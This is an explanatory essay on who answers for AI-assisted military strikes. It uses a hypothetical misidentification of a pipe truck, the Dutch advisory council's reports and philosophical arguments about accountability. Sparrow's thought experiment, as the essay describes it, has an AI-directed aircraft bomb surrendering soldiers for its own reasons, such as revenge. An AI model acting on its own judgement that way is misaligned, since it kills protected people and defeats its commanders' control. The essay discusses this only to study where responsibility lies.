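# Human decisions in AI-assisted targeting, and responsibility for using a system on a task it does not suit

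## Where people make decisions in an AI-assisted strike

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence to help find and choose what they attack. The software sorts through drone video, satellite pictures, phone records and written reports, and shows possible targets to officers, who decide whether to strike. The best-known such system in the US military is the Maven Smart System. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that a 20-person team in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used it to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003.

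When an AI-assisted strike kills the wrong people, it can be hard to say who is responsible. Software picked the target, an officer approved it in a hurry, and whoever chose the software may have been far away. One reply is that a person was responsible all along, because somebody decided to use that system for that task in that place. This is the decision to deploy, and the person or body that makes it is the deployer. Whether that reply is right depends on what else people decided before the strike and what they could have known at the time.

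### One strike, from design to impact

In a simplified, hypothetical case, an army is losing soldiers to truck-mounted rocket launchers, and a company offers software that looks for these trucks in drone video. The company's engineers define what a launcher looks like by choosing the pictures from which the software learns, and most of the pictures they can get show launchers in open desert. They also set how closely a vehicle must resemble a launcher before the software marks it, and they leave out a count of nearby civilians because the army did not ask for one. These are already decisions about what the army may end up attacking. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) make the general point in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that people may have to specify types of target during design and development, before anyone takes the system into the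 field.

The defence ministry tests the software on a desert range, where it finds nine out of ten launchers and rarely marks anything else. An official approves it for finding launchers in open country. According to a 2023 Department of Defense release, US policy requires a similar test for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, which must have performed well "under realistic conditions". Which conditions are realistic depends on where the army expects to fight.

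A year later the front has reached a river town, and the launchers are now hidden in its streets. The general in command makes the decision to deploy by ordering the targeting staff to search the town with the same software. The general knows that the software passed its test but may not know where the test took place.

The staff also keep a database of places that the army might attack. Two years ago an analyst listed a walled yard at the edge of the town as an enemy vehicle depot. The enemy has since left and vegetable traders have moved in, but nobody has changed the entry. Although no one explicitly chose to keep it, people did decide how many analysts to put on old entries and how often to review them. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018), which draws on conversations with more than fifty military practitioners, describes two checks that NATO forces make at this point. In vetting,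 staff ask whether the intelligence behind a target is correct and whether the target serves the enemy as recorded in the file. In validation, they ask whether an attack would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law. Ekelhof suggests that intelligence staff arguably do 85 to 90 per cent of all targeting, so an error in their files can affect much of the process.

One morning a drone films a truck carrying irrigation pipes in the yard. The software marks it as a probable launcher, and the old depot entry pushes it up the list. The approver, an officer, has four minutes to accept or reject it, with a blurred picture, a high score, and a map reference that matches a known depot. (The analyst in Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, another fictional strike, gets three minutes.) A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks calculates that the reported tempo of the US war with Iran, a thousand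 strikes in a day, allows about 86 seconds per decision. That figure assumes the decisions came one after another, but a large headquarters makes many at once, so individual approvers may have had longer. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, also makes a rejection less likely.

The officer approves. A drone crew sees people around the truck, mistakes them for soldiers loading rockets, and releases the weapon. The weapon lands where they aimed it and kills eleven traders.

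The kill chain is the military name for the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. A common version is find, fix (establish the exact position), track, target, engage, assess. In the invented strike the chain takes less than an hour, and only the approver and the crew make decisions during it. The engineers, the ministry's official, the general and the analysts made theirs weeks or years earlier. In Ekelhof's account of NATO practice, people also make many decisions before the chain, which belongs to the fifth of six phases. By the time it starts, commanders have set their aims, staff have developed the targets, matched weapons to them and estimated the harm to civilians, and the commander has given final approval. Self-defence is an exception, because an incoming missile leaves no time for such an elaborate process, and nearly everything depends on what people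 decided in advance.

### Decision support systems, autonomous weapons and the loop

The launcher software is a decision support system, which finds, ranks or describes possible targets for people who then decide. An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision support system may send its output directly to a weapon, but the ICRC (the International Committee of the Red Cross) does not count the result as an autonomous weapon so long as a human makes the decision. Blanchard and Bruun explain the difference by how an error leads to a death. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a pipe truck for a launcher will attack the truck unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision support system has no effect until a person believes it and acts on it.

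*AI Decision Support Systems*, from the think tank IAPS, argues that these systems structure the choice before a person makes it, so they may be less safe than they look. In the invented strike, for example, the approver never saw the forty trucks that the software did not select, or a picture of the yard on a market day.

An armed force can turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one by changing a setting or an order, so the hardware alone does not determine which kind it is. Somebody has to decide on that change. The US Patriot air defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system engages it independently. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself. Its maker's chief executive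 said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision on each attack.

People often describe the human role in an attack in relation to a loop, the cycle of selecting and engaging a target. The Advisory Council on International Affairs, which advises the Dutch government and parliament, gives examples in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015). With a human in the loop, a person selects the target and the weapon carries out the attack, as with the Tomahawk cruise missile. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets itself while a person watches and can intervene, as with Goalkeeper, a system that defends ships at close range. With a human out of the loop, nobody can halt the attack after activation. One example is the Israeli Harpy, which flies a search pattern over a set area and attacks enemy radars that fit its criteria. Its operators know the type of target,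 the area and the duration, but not which radar it will hit.

The boundary between "on the loop" and "out of the loop" is not sharp. The council grants that a person on the loop may have too little time to prevent a wrong engagement and may only be able to shut the system down afterwards. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, classes Phalanx, a US Navy system comparable to Goalkeeper, as out of the loop even though a person can control it, because no human can monitor and react at the machine's pace. The entry treats the difference as one of degree, which seems right, since the value of a right to intervene depends on how much time and information the person has.

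US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is a looser standard than requiring a human in the loop. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials often cite a human-in-the-loop requirement, although the policy does not contain one.

### The narrow loop and the wider loop

So far, "the loop" has meant only the last steps, selecting and attacking a particular target, which the Dutch council calls the narrow loop. Its wider loop covers the whole targeting process, including choosing aims, weapons and where to use them. In the invented strike, the approver and the crew are in the narrow loop, and the general and the analysts are in the wider one. The engineers and the ministry's official are at the edge of the wider loop. They chose no target in this war, but they decided what the software would mark and where the army was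 allowed to use it.

A statement about "the loop" can therefore be true in one sense and misleading in the other. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June 2026, describes a revised US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon has not released. Bloomberg's reporters saw a reference in it to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". These statements may not conflict, since the first is about future systems and the second describes present practice. But the official's statement would also be true of an army that kept people out of the narrow loop entirely, if it counted the decision to deploy as the critical one.

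For autonomous weapons, the council considers the decision to deploy and activate the weapon to be the definitive decision to use force, because nobody approves the individual target. With a decision support system, less of the decision shifts to this earlier stage, because a person still approves the system's output before an attack. SIPRI (2020), the Stockholm peace research institute, warns that any such shift keeps people in the decision but at a greater distance in time, space and understanding from its consequences. ICRAC (2019), a campaigning committee of experts on robot arms control, finds it overly permissive to treat control at the planning stage as sufficient.

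### Scope, and how a deployer exceeds it

A system's scope is the set of tasks and conditions for which its makers designed it, testers tried it and the responsible authority approved it. The launcher software's scope is limited to finding launcher trucks in open country and suggesting them for a person to check, and the general's order went outside that scope.

The most obvious way to use a system on a task it does not suit is to move it to a new setting. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a report for the Georgetown research centre CSET, that systems built on deep learning, the dominant method in AI, tend to fail where conditions differ meaningfully from those of their training. They give the example of a model trained to pick out flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston, which may do badly on images of Russia or Germany because the landscape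 looks different. Operators do not always notice the decline. In the river town, the software meets scaffolding, awnings and pipe trucks, none of which were on the test range, so the general cannot infer from the figure of nine in ten how often it will mistake them for launchers.

A deployer can also keep the setting and change the kind of target. Say the general wants to strike the workshops where the enemy repairs its launchers. A launcher has a recognisable shape, but a repair shop looks like any other garage and is a target only because of what people do inside, so adjusting the picture-matching can't solve the problem. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against things that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships, and generally where there are no civilians. It also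 reports that the limits on where these weapons operate and what they attack have recently loosened.

It is harder to notice when people rely on a check that the system does not perform, because the setting and the target may both be approved. The approver in the invented strike read the high score as confirmation that the yard was still a depot. The software had measured how closely a truck resembled a launcher and had looked up an old entry, but it could not check whether that entry was still correct. Probasco and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a language model summarises reports for a trained intelligence officer who knows enough to catch omissions and inventions. If a senior commander without that knowledge uses the same tool, that check is lost. Probasco and colleagues expect this kind of overreach with general-purpose chatbots, because a chatbot's fluency on every subject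 gives users little sense of what it has been tested to do.

A system used outside its scope may still work, and using it may be justified. An army under rocket fire may have nothing better, and the launcher software might do better in the town than exhausted analysts. But nobody knows whether it will, so a deployer who goes ahead is taking a risk of unknown size with other people's lives. Probasco and colleagues want commanders to set the time, place and context of use, and to be ready to withdraw a system when conditions change.

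### Four meanings of "responsible"

The question who was responsible for the traders' deaths can mean at least four things, and the answers differ.

Asking who is responsible for the traders' deaths can mean asking who caused them. The engineers, the official, the general, the analysts, the approver and the crew all did something, or failed to do something, and if any of them had acted differently the traders would probably be alive. Even a small contribution counts as causing a harm in this sense. If a human decision was always involved, it follows by itself only that some human always helped to cause the result.

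People deserve blame when they act badly given what they knew or should have found out, and could have acted otherwise. If the general read the test report and saw that nobody had tried the software in a town, blaming the general is easy to defend. If the ministry's summary did not mention that the tests took place in a desert, whoever wrote it deserves much of the blame, though the general may still deserve some for sending the software into a town without asking where it had worked before.

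A person or state is legally liable when the law lets a court or other authority impose punishment or compensation. Liability and blame do not always go together. A person may deserve blame for carelessness that no criminal court can punish, and a state may owe compensation for a strike in which none of its officials did anything blameworthy.

Finally, a person's position can make them responsible for preventing a harm, as a lifeguard is responsible for swimmers before anyone gets into difficulty. The ICRC holds that those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must determine whether it is lawful and remain accountable for that judgement. The law binds the people who use a system, not the system itself. Its rules on precautions in attack require them to do what is feasible to verify that the target is military and to spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that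 the target is not military. What is feasible depends on the time and information available, and other people's decisions had left the approver with four minutes and an outdated file.

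## The 2015 Dutch report that traced responsibility to the decision to deploy

In April 2015 the Dutch ministers of foreign affairs and defence asked for advice on autonomous weapons, including whether such weapons would change who answers for an attack. The Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV, by its Dutch initials) and the CAVV, a committee that advises on international law, replied jointly that October. In their view, accountability would shift to the earlier decision to deploy rather than disappear. They disagreed with Human Rights Watch and ICRAC, which had argued that no individual can answer for a weapon's mistakes once it selects its own targets, and which wanted a ban partly for that reason.

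### The argument in premises

The council's reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. People set the target criteria. Before an autonomous weapon goes into action, people decide what type of target it may attack, in what area and for how long.
2. People decide to deploy the weapon in a particular environment. The commander who does so knows the type of target, but not which individual target the weapon will hit.
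3. The law of war binds that decision. Without sufficient certainty that the weapon will attack military targets, that harm to civilians will not be excessive and that precautions are in place, deploying it is unlawful.
4. Therefore accountability moves to an earlier point. It passes from the soldier who would have picked the target to the commander who deploys the weapon, and potentially to the person who activates it.

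The council made the first premise stronger than it needed to be. It held that an autonomous weapon "does not make any decisions", because it only responds to what its sensors detect by following rules that people wrote.

The premises support a narrower conclusion than the council's, which was that accountability can always be traced back to a human action. Tracing a death to someone's action shows only that the person helped to cause it, and the third premise adds blame or liability only where the deployment was unlawful. Suppose a commander sends a well-tested weapon over an empty stretch of sea, and a hidden software fault directs it at a fishing boat. The attack can be traced to the commander's decision to deploy the weapon, but there was nothing wrong with that decision.

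The council considered cases in which people program and deploy a weapon lawfully, but it then attacks unlawfully because of hacking or a technical failure. It replied that other weapons fail too, and that a commander who accepts a significant risk of failure may be reckless. It did not identify any individual who would be responsible when the risk was small. That may be acceptable, since armies already treat some malfunctions as accidents, but then "no accountability gap" means only that the gap is no larger than with other weapons. Philosophers such as Robert Sparrow also ask whether it is fair to blame an officer for what an unpredictable machine later does.

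The council's argument was about autonomous weapons, where nobody approves the individual target. It also applies to decision support systems, though there the person who approves the target may be responsible as well as the deployer. The council observed that several people can usually be held responsible for an attack, because people make decisions about the use of force at several points.

### The test for an unsuitable task

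The council tells commanders not to deploy a weapon that does not suit the situation. It gives the example, from the British campaign group Article 36, of a weapon that recognises vehicles by their heat and shape. In a populated area, such a weapon might attack a school bus.

If a commander deploys anyway, the council considers whether the decision was reckless, meaning that the commander knowingly accepted a substantial and unjustified risk of causing harm. The council says that under Dutch law, commanders are liable for a war crime if they knowingly accept a substantial risk that using a given weapon in a given environment will result in one. Its examples of conduct that would meet this standard include using a system in a different kind of situation from the one its makers had in mind and leaving it to badly trained operators. For the latter, it cites a ruling against Eritrea over an air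 raid on Mekele, in Ethiopia, by "utterly inexperienced" pilots. Prosecutions might have to rely on national law, since most scholars read Article 30 of the International Criminal Court's statute as excluding recklessness.

The council's example requires only a mismatch between the system and the situation, so by this test the general who sent the launcher software into the river town looks reckless. But the definition of recklessness requires knowingly accepting a risk, and the general may have sincerely believed software that finds launchers in one place would find them anywhere. Strictly speaking, someone who never noticed a risk is at most careless.

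The council makes this excuse harder to use, though it does not rule it out. It expects commanders to know how likely a weapon is to misread its sensors, which environments it suits and whether civilians are present. It expects states to test their weapons properly, and to train and inform the people who deploy them. It does not accept a weapon's complexity, or the delay between activation and attack, as grounds for calling a result unforeseeable, and treats both as reasons to hold back. So if the general did not know about the desert tests, either the general neglected a duty to ask or the ministry neglected a duty to tell the general, though perhaps not a duty that a criminal court can enforce.

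The test also depends on someone having specified the type of situation a system is for. A desert clearly differs from a town, but many changes of setting are less clear-cut. Dutch procedure partly solves this problem. According to the government's written answers to the lower house of parliament, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2016), Dutch weapons reviewers can approve a weapon on the condition that its use follows specific rules. A commander who breaks such a rule can't easily claim to have missed the risk. The government added that approval alone proves little about later use. Types of landmine and cluster munition that treaties now ban had once passed similar reviews, partly because reviewers assess whether an army could use a weapon lawfully, not whether it will.

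### The ten-year horizon and the unanticipated target

The council limited its conclusion in two ways. It said only that people would stay in the wider loop for at least ten years, a period that ended in October 2025. It also said a true accountability gap could emerge with weapons that adapt to changing surroundings by themselves and attack targets that nobody programmed or anticipated, though it thought such weapons unlikely for several decades.

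Commanders still decide whether to use AI systems, so the second premise still holds, and the end of the ten years does not refute the argument. The exception is the bigger problem, because it has become harder to say which systems fall under it. The council assumed that people program the criteria, as they do for the radar-hunting Harpy. Software that learns from pictures has no such written list, and nobody can say in advance everything it will match. When the launcher software marks a truck full of irrigation pipes, it is accurate to say both that it applied a category people chose and that it picked a target nobody anticipated.

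The council would probably have called this a misidentification. It expected commanders to know whether a weapon's settings could allow attacks on false targets. Commanders can meet that expectation if testing has given them a usable estimate of how often such errors happen. They have no such estimate when someone uses a system for a task it does not suit, so even an ordinary system then comes close to the council's exception.

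### The strong claim and the weak claim

Saying that a human was responsible can rest on the stronger claim that a person judges every strike, with enough time and information to reject it, or on the weaker claim that a person decided to use the system. The council defended only the weaker claim. It could not have defended the stronger one, because it defined autonomous weapons as weapons that nobody can stop after launch and whose individual targets nobody knows beforehand.

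Having a person approve every strike does not make the strong claim true either. The council wrote that an operator who merely presses a button when it lights up, with no other information, does not have meaningful human control. An army could have such an operator approve every attack without anyone judging the strikes.

American officials often make statements that sound like the strong claim but commit them only to the weak one. At a hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) on 30 April 2026, two months into the war with Iran, Senator Gillibrand complained that she had not yet heard Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rule out AI making final targeting decisions, even with nuclear weapons. Hegseth returned to the point during the next senator's turn and said, "There is a human in the loop on decisions that are made." He added that to suggest otherwise was to suggest that "somehow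 AI is running targeting". The senator thanked him and changed the subject.

Hegseth did not say which decisions or which loop he meant. He may have meant the strong claim, that somebody weighs each target before an attack. But his sentence would also be true if somebody pressed the lit button each time, or if the only human decision was to switch the system on.

In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas of CNN quotes firmer statements from Hegseth's appearance: "humans make decisions" and "AI is not making lethal decisions". These are closer to the strong claim, but they still depend on what counts as a decision. If a weapon never makes decisions, as the council held, then "AI is not making lethal decisions" is true even of the Harpy.

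President Trump made a similar promise to Time magazine in early April, Good Morning America reported. "I wouldn't allow AI to do it," he said, adding that a president has to make that decision. If the promise covers individual targets, it could not be kept in practice. Michael Kurilla, the retired general who oversaw the 2025 bombing of Iran, said his command had built a system that could handle over a thousand targets every 24 hours. A president could decide to start such a campaign, or to use nuclear weapons in it, but could not judge each target.

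A Pentagon official told CNN that the human operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for the lawful use of any AI tool. The official's statement was less clear about control. Its position on responsibility is close to the council's conclusion and requires only the weak claim. The official did not say how to divide responsibility between an operator who had a few minutes and the commander who chose the tool. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that investigators looking into a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system behind it. Having a human in the loop does not settle that question, which applies to the deployer as much as to the approver.

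### The objection from GroenLinks

The Dutch government accepted the council's argument in March 2016. In *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie*, the foreign and defence ministers, Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert (2016), agreed that there is no accountability gap as long as people exercise meaningful control in the wider loop. They stressed training for those who deploy such weapons, which was already a condition for using the Patriot and the Goalkeeper. They rejected fully autonomous weapons in advance but also opposed a moratorium on developing them.

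GroenLinks, a left-wing green party, objected that control in the wider loop was too low a standard. It wanted control at least "on the loop", with someone able to intervene, and it called for a ban on autonomous weapons. In written questions to the ministers, it asked whether the government would find it desirable for weapons to fight out a war under a targeting process that people had set up beforehand, with an evaluation afterwards. It also asked whether greater autonomy makes it harder to identify who is liable, and whether weapons could keep fighting after the people responsible for them no longer supported the attack.

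Other parties had related doubts. D66, a centrist party, pointed out that armies sometimes base plans on incomplete or mistaken intelligence. It also passed on a warning from the peace organisation PAX that criteria set in advance can quickly go out of date during a battle. The Socialist Party asked about weapons that stay in the air for a long time while the situation below changes.

The government told GroenLinks that every attack must be under meaningful human control, and that it could not imagine autonomous weapons fighting a whole war. It had also told the Socialist Party that weapons may in principle select and attack targets autonomously, provided people have enough control before and after. Control over every attack could therefore consist of a decision that somebody made before any target had appeared. When D66 asked whether people must still be able to intervene during use, the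 government said no. It explained that a commander who expects changes that could affect the result should judge the weapon unsuitable and not use it, and that with the technology of the time very few situations would be suitable for using one.

The GroenLinks party asked whether greater autonomy makes the responsible people harder to identify. The government replied that it creates no liability problem as long as there is meaningful human control in the wider loop. This reply assumes what GroenLinks was questioning. Yet the government's own answers quoted the ICRC as finding it unclear whether control during development and deployment can make up for having little or none during the attack.

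Control on the loop can leave too little time to react, but it can deal with a kind of error that a decision to deploy can't. A commander may choose a suitable weapon for an empty area on Monday, and civilians may move in on Wednesday. Only someone who is still watching and can still stop the weapon can respond to that change.

### What the 2021 update changed

The Advisory Council on International Affairs and the CAVV updated their advice in 2021, at the government's request (the English edition is dated April 2022). The council now urged the government to pursue an explicit ban on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without any human involvement. It argued that the law of war already rules these weapons out, because they cannot apply its principles by themselves, so a treaty would only spell out an existing prohibition. The number of states and armed groups working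 on AI-based weapons had grown since 2015. For semi-autonomous weapons, over which people keep some control, the council recommended regulation and investment.

It also dropped the "loop" terms, which it said had not helped the international effort to clarify concepts and rules, and adopted a scale of five levels instead. At the first level, a person selects the targets and starts any attack. At the fifth, the weapon does both, based on goals that people set when they planned the mission or activated the weapon. The council says there is no meaningful human control at this level.

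This is hard to reconcile with the 2015 report, in which setting the criteria and deciding to deploy could amount to meaningful control, or with the update's own examples. In 2015 the Harpy was the council's main example of a weapon with a human out of the loop. The update lists it as semi-autonomous, so a ban would not cover it, although the description of the fifth level seems to fit it well. The update therefore leaves unclear whether a decision to deploy is enough by itself, but the council clearly had less confidence in that decision than before.

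Its main remedy was to have people exercise control at every stage, from design and testing through purchase to use, so that control never depended on a single decision or a single person. Designers, for example, should make a weapon deactivate if it runs for longer, or over a larger area, than planned. Politicians could permit a system only at sea, only outside towns or only for defence. Commanders should consider the type of target, the duration, the area and the presence of civilians. Several of these measures set limits on a system's use in the machine itself or in the orders, which makes it harder for a deployer to exceed those limits without noticing.

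In 2015 the council placed accountability primarily with the commander who deploys the weapon and the soldier who activates it. But when many people each control part of the process, all of them may do their part properly and the outcome may still be terrible. The council later admitted that in such a case it is "quite possible that nobody can be held legally liable". It considers it morally indefensible to convict an operator over a malfunction that nobody could foresee, and it says developers are hard to hold liable because they work so far from the battlefield. Military law still makes commanders responsible for everything their forces do, and a government can discipline them even for unforeseeable incidents, but this risks punishing them for failures they could not have prevented. The council still holds that a person always decides to deploy the weapon, but it no longer holds that an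 individual will always be liable for the result.

To fill this gap, the council suggested that states consider strict liability, under which a state pays for damage whether or not anyone was negligent. Treaties already impose this for some activities in space. The council was thinking particularly of technical defects and design flaws. The change would require a new treaty, and states would still owe nothing for harm from lawful attacks on military targets. If a design flaw had made the software mark the pipe truck, strict liability might let the traders' families receive compensation without proving fault. The outcome is less clear if the cause was the outdated database entry. Either way, the payment would not settle whether the general, the analysts or the approver deserved blame.

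The council also advised the government to request another update in good time, given the pace of change. Ministers Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022) replied in *Letter of 17 June 2022 to the House of Representatives*. They accepted the recommendation for a ban in full, but wanted wording that excluded the Goalkeeper and the Patriot. They declined to endorse a specific definition of meaningful human control, because a missile approaching over open sea calls for a different degree of control than fighting in a crowded town. They promised only to explore the options for strict liability.

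## Sparrow's killer robot and the objection that deploying is not enough

The Dutch advisers answered the supposed responsibility gap by holding the commander who deploys the weapon responsible. Sparrow had considered the same answer eight years earlier in *Killer Robots* (2007) and rejected it as unfair to the commander. If Sparrow is right, every strike can involve a human decision and still leave a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which someone should answer although it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. Sparrow's argument is mainly about who deserves blame, while lawyers have a separate dispute about whether AI widens such a gap in criminal law.

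### The bombing of a surrendering column

Sparrow imagines an uncrewed aircraft, directed by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have put down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. He stipulates that the AI understands the situation, has not mistaken its target or its orders, and acts for its own reasons, such as the burden of guarding prisoners or revenge for robots that the enemy destroyed. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when an AI does it.

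Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that killing people without this responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why the deaths happened. He accepts that nobody is responsible for some deaths in war, such as accidental ones, but he objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to find a responsible person.

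The programmers are the obvious people to blame, and Sparrow would blame them if they had been negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle anyway takes over the responsibility. A machine that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

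Blaming the machine makes sense only if someone can punish it, and Sparrow thinks punishment requires suffering. Destroying the aircraft would punish it only if it suffered in a way that people would regret if it were innocent. If it could suffer like that, sending it to war would be as serious as sending a soldier, and armies would lose their main reason for building it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues instead that future robots could deserve blame without feeling pain if engineers made them sensitive to moral criticism and able to correct themselves, though no current weapon is close to having these abilities.

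That leaves the officer who ordered the attack. Sparrow holds that an officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will land off target, and so is responsible for whoever they kill. The same reasoning might apply to an autonomous weapon if it were merely unpredictable, but Sparrow thinks the weapon also chooses its own targets, and the officer's orders influence that choice without determining it. The more the machine really chooses, the more the officer has to answer for decisions that the officer did not control, and at some point this becomes unfair. Sparrow does not say where that point is, and admits that the sense in which the machine "could" have chosen differently is somewhat mysterious.

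Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes decisions that no commander fully controls, yet is too young to be fully responsible for them. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to be in the same position for the foreseeable future. An army that uses them must then be unfair either to the dead, if nobody is held responsible for their deaths, or to the officer, if it punishes the officer for something outside the officer's control.

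### How much of this applies to existing weapons

Sparrow's argument in *Killer Robots* covers less than the title suggests. Sparrow concedes that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were comparable to long-range artillery, and that having a person approve every attack would avoid the problem for some time. The launcher software in the river town has no wish for revenge, and when it marks a pipe truck, it makes the kind of error that Sparrow excluded from the thought experiment. For systems like this, Sparrow's own reasoning supports holding the deployer responsible. Sparrow's later paper *Robots and respect* has a similar limit, since its strongest argument, that killing by robot fails to respect the enemy's humanity, works only if the robot itself does the killing and is not just its users' means of killing.

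One passage does apply to decision support systems. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose AI turns radar signals into icons marked friend or foe. He leaves open whether the pilot is responsible if an icon is wrong and the pilot fires. The approver in the river town is in much the same position.

Part of the argument against blaming the officer does not depend on machines being able to choose. If it is unfair to blame people for what they did not control, it is unfair whether the cause was a robot's choice or a statistical error. Anyone who defends the deployer's responsibility has to answer this objection, even if nobody ever builds Sparrow's aircraft.

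### Tools, agents and child soldiers

Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, argues that either the machine is a moral agent and is itself responsible, or responsibility falls on the people who contributed to the harm. Those people are responsible to the extent that they knew or should have known about the harm and could have acted otherwise. If nobody could have foreseen it, on his view, it was an accident like any other equipment failure. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), the journal article on which the essay is based, calls it incoherent to suppose that a machine makes genuine decisions without being responsible for them.

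Child soldiers make that hard to accept, because a ten-year-old makes real decisions without being fully responsible for them. Simpson and Müller (2015) give a better reply in *Just War and Robots' Killings*. They agree that there is a middle ground between making no decisions and being fully responsible for them, but deny that it clears commanders of responsibility. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys murdered the British toddler James Bulger, and Simpson and Müller think nobody was fully responsible, assuming the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. But Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and armed them. Simpson and Müller hold Kony and his lieutenants responsible for what those children did, because it is negligent to give a dangerous task to someone who lacks the competence for it. They compare this to giving a learner driver the car keys and staying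 at home.

This reply works especially well when a weapon is used on a task it does not suit, because the negligence lies in giving it a task it is not competent to do. The reply is less useful when the weapon seemed competent. Similarly, lending a car to someone who has passed a driving test is not negligent, unless the lender knows that the test was on empty roads and the driver is heading for a city.

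Robillard's condition about what people knew or should have known does not depend on the either/or argument, but it does not say how to divide responsibility among many people. For that, Robillard (2025), in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, suggests borrowing from compensation law, such as the rules on liability in the supply of medicines, but admits that the result would be imprecise. In the same essay, Robillard says that responsibility falls back on people "with no moral remainder left over", but also allows for genuine accidents for which nobody is responsible, so this denial of a gap is as limited as the Dutch council's.

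### What the officer controls

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, grants Sparrow that responsibility requires control and argues that the officer has enough of it. On Himmelreich's definition, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order that meets two conditions:

1. If the commander gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations.
2. If the commander did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

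Suppose a commander orders a weapon to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs a particular truck. In a slightly different situation it might have bombed another truck or none, so the commander did not control that bombing. But the commander did control the broader outcome that the weapon is deployed and bombs some target or none. Himmelreich calls this a probabilistic outcome and treats control over it as control over a risk.

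Himmelreich uses two examples to argue that this is enough. In the first, a killer starts a machine that kills one of two captives at random. The killer did not control which captive died, but nobody would accept that as an excuse. In the second, the head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, and the climber and one ranger die. The team leader meant well and may have decided correctly, but still has to explain why they took the risk. Himmelreich often uses "responsible" to mean answerable, that is, owing people an explanation and perhaps an apology. Whether the commander also deserves blame depends on the available evidence and the duties of the role, and Himmelreich leaves that question open.

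The argument refutes the claim that the officer has no relevant control. But "some target or no target" covers everything that can happen after launch, so controlling this outcome only means controlling whether to launch. The definition is informative only if it includes the odds of each possibility. Himmelreich expects commanders to learn these odds from tests before deployment, which is reasonable when the weapon is used on the task it was tested on. For a task it does not suit, the tests give the wrong odds or none. Himmelreich also points out that anyone can foresee that mistakes might happen, but the officer still would not know how many to expect.

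### Accepting the blame in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, agree with Sparrow that it is unfair to impose responsibility on the officer. They propose that a president or general accept it voluntarily instead. As a condition of holding office, this person would publicly accept, before any deployment, the blame or praise for whatever the robots do. Champagne and Tonkens call this "blank check" responsibility. If nobody is willing to accept it, the robots should not be deployed. They compare the person who accepts it to a ship's captain, who answers for the crew's misconduct even when the captain did nothing to cause it. They admit that this resembles scapegoating, but they think that informed consent removes what is wrong with it.

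Consent can make it fair to place a burden on someone without making that person guilty. A mother who offers to serve her son's prison sentence for robbery has still not robbed anyone. Champagne and Tonkens reply to this kind of worry that responsibility does not always need a causal link. But their signatory has done something by allowing the deployment. How much blame the signatory deserves for that depends on what they knew about the risk, whether or not they signed.

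The proposal may do more good before an attack than after it. Champagne and Tonkens expect people who face punishment to check carefully how the robots behave. Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind?*, doubts that armies would carry out the punishment. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine others, seven of them children. The Pentagon called it a tragic mistake and punished nobody, even though people had made the decisions. Chomanski also worries that if armies did carry out the punishment, officers might refuse to use a system that would save lives, because people rarely blame an official for the harm that caution causes. Chomanski mainly criticizes a later proposal of the same type, but suggests that Champagne and Tonkens face similar difficulties.

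### Tolerable failure rates and who sets them

Simpson and Müller start from the way people already assign responsibility for engineered things, such as a bridge with a posted limit of five tons. If a seven-ton truck brings it down, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. If it gives way in rain expected once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is responsible, because the money for a stronger bridge was better spent elsewhere. They call the required degree of reliability the tolerance level.

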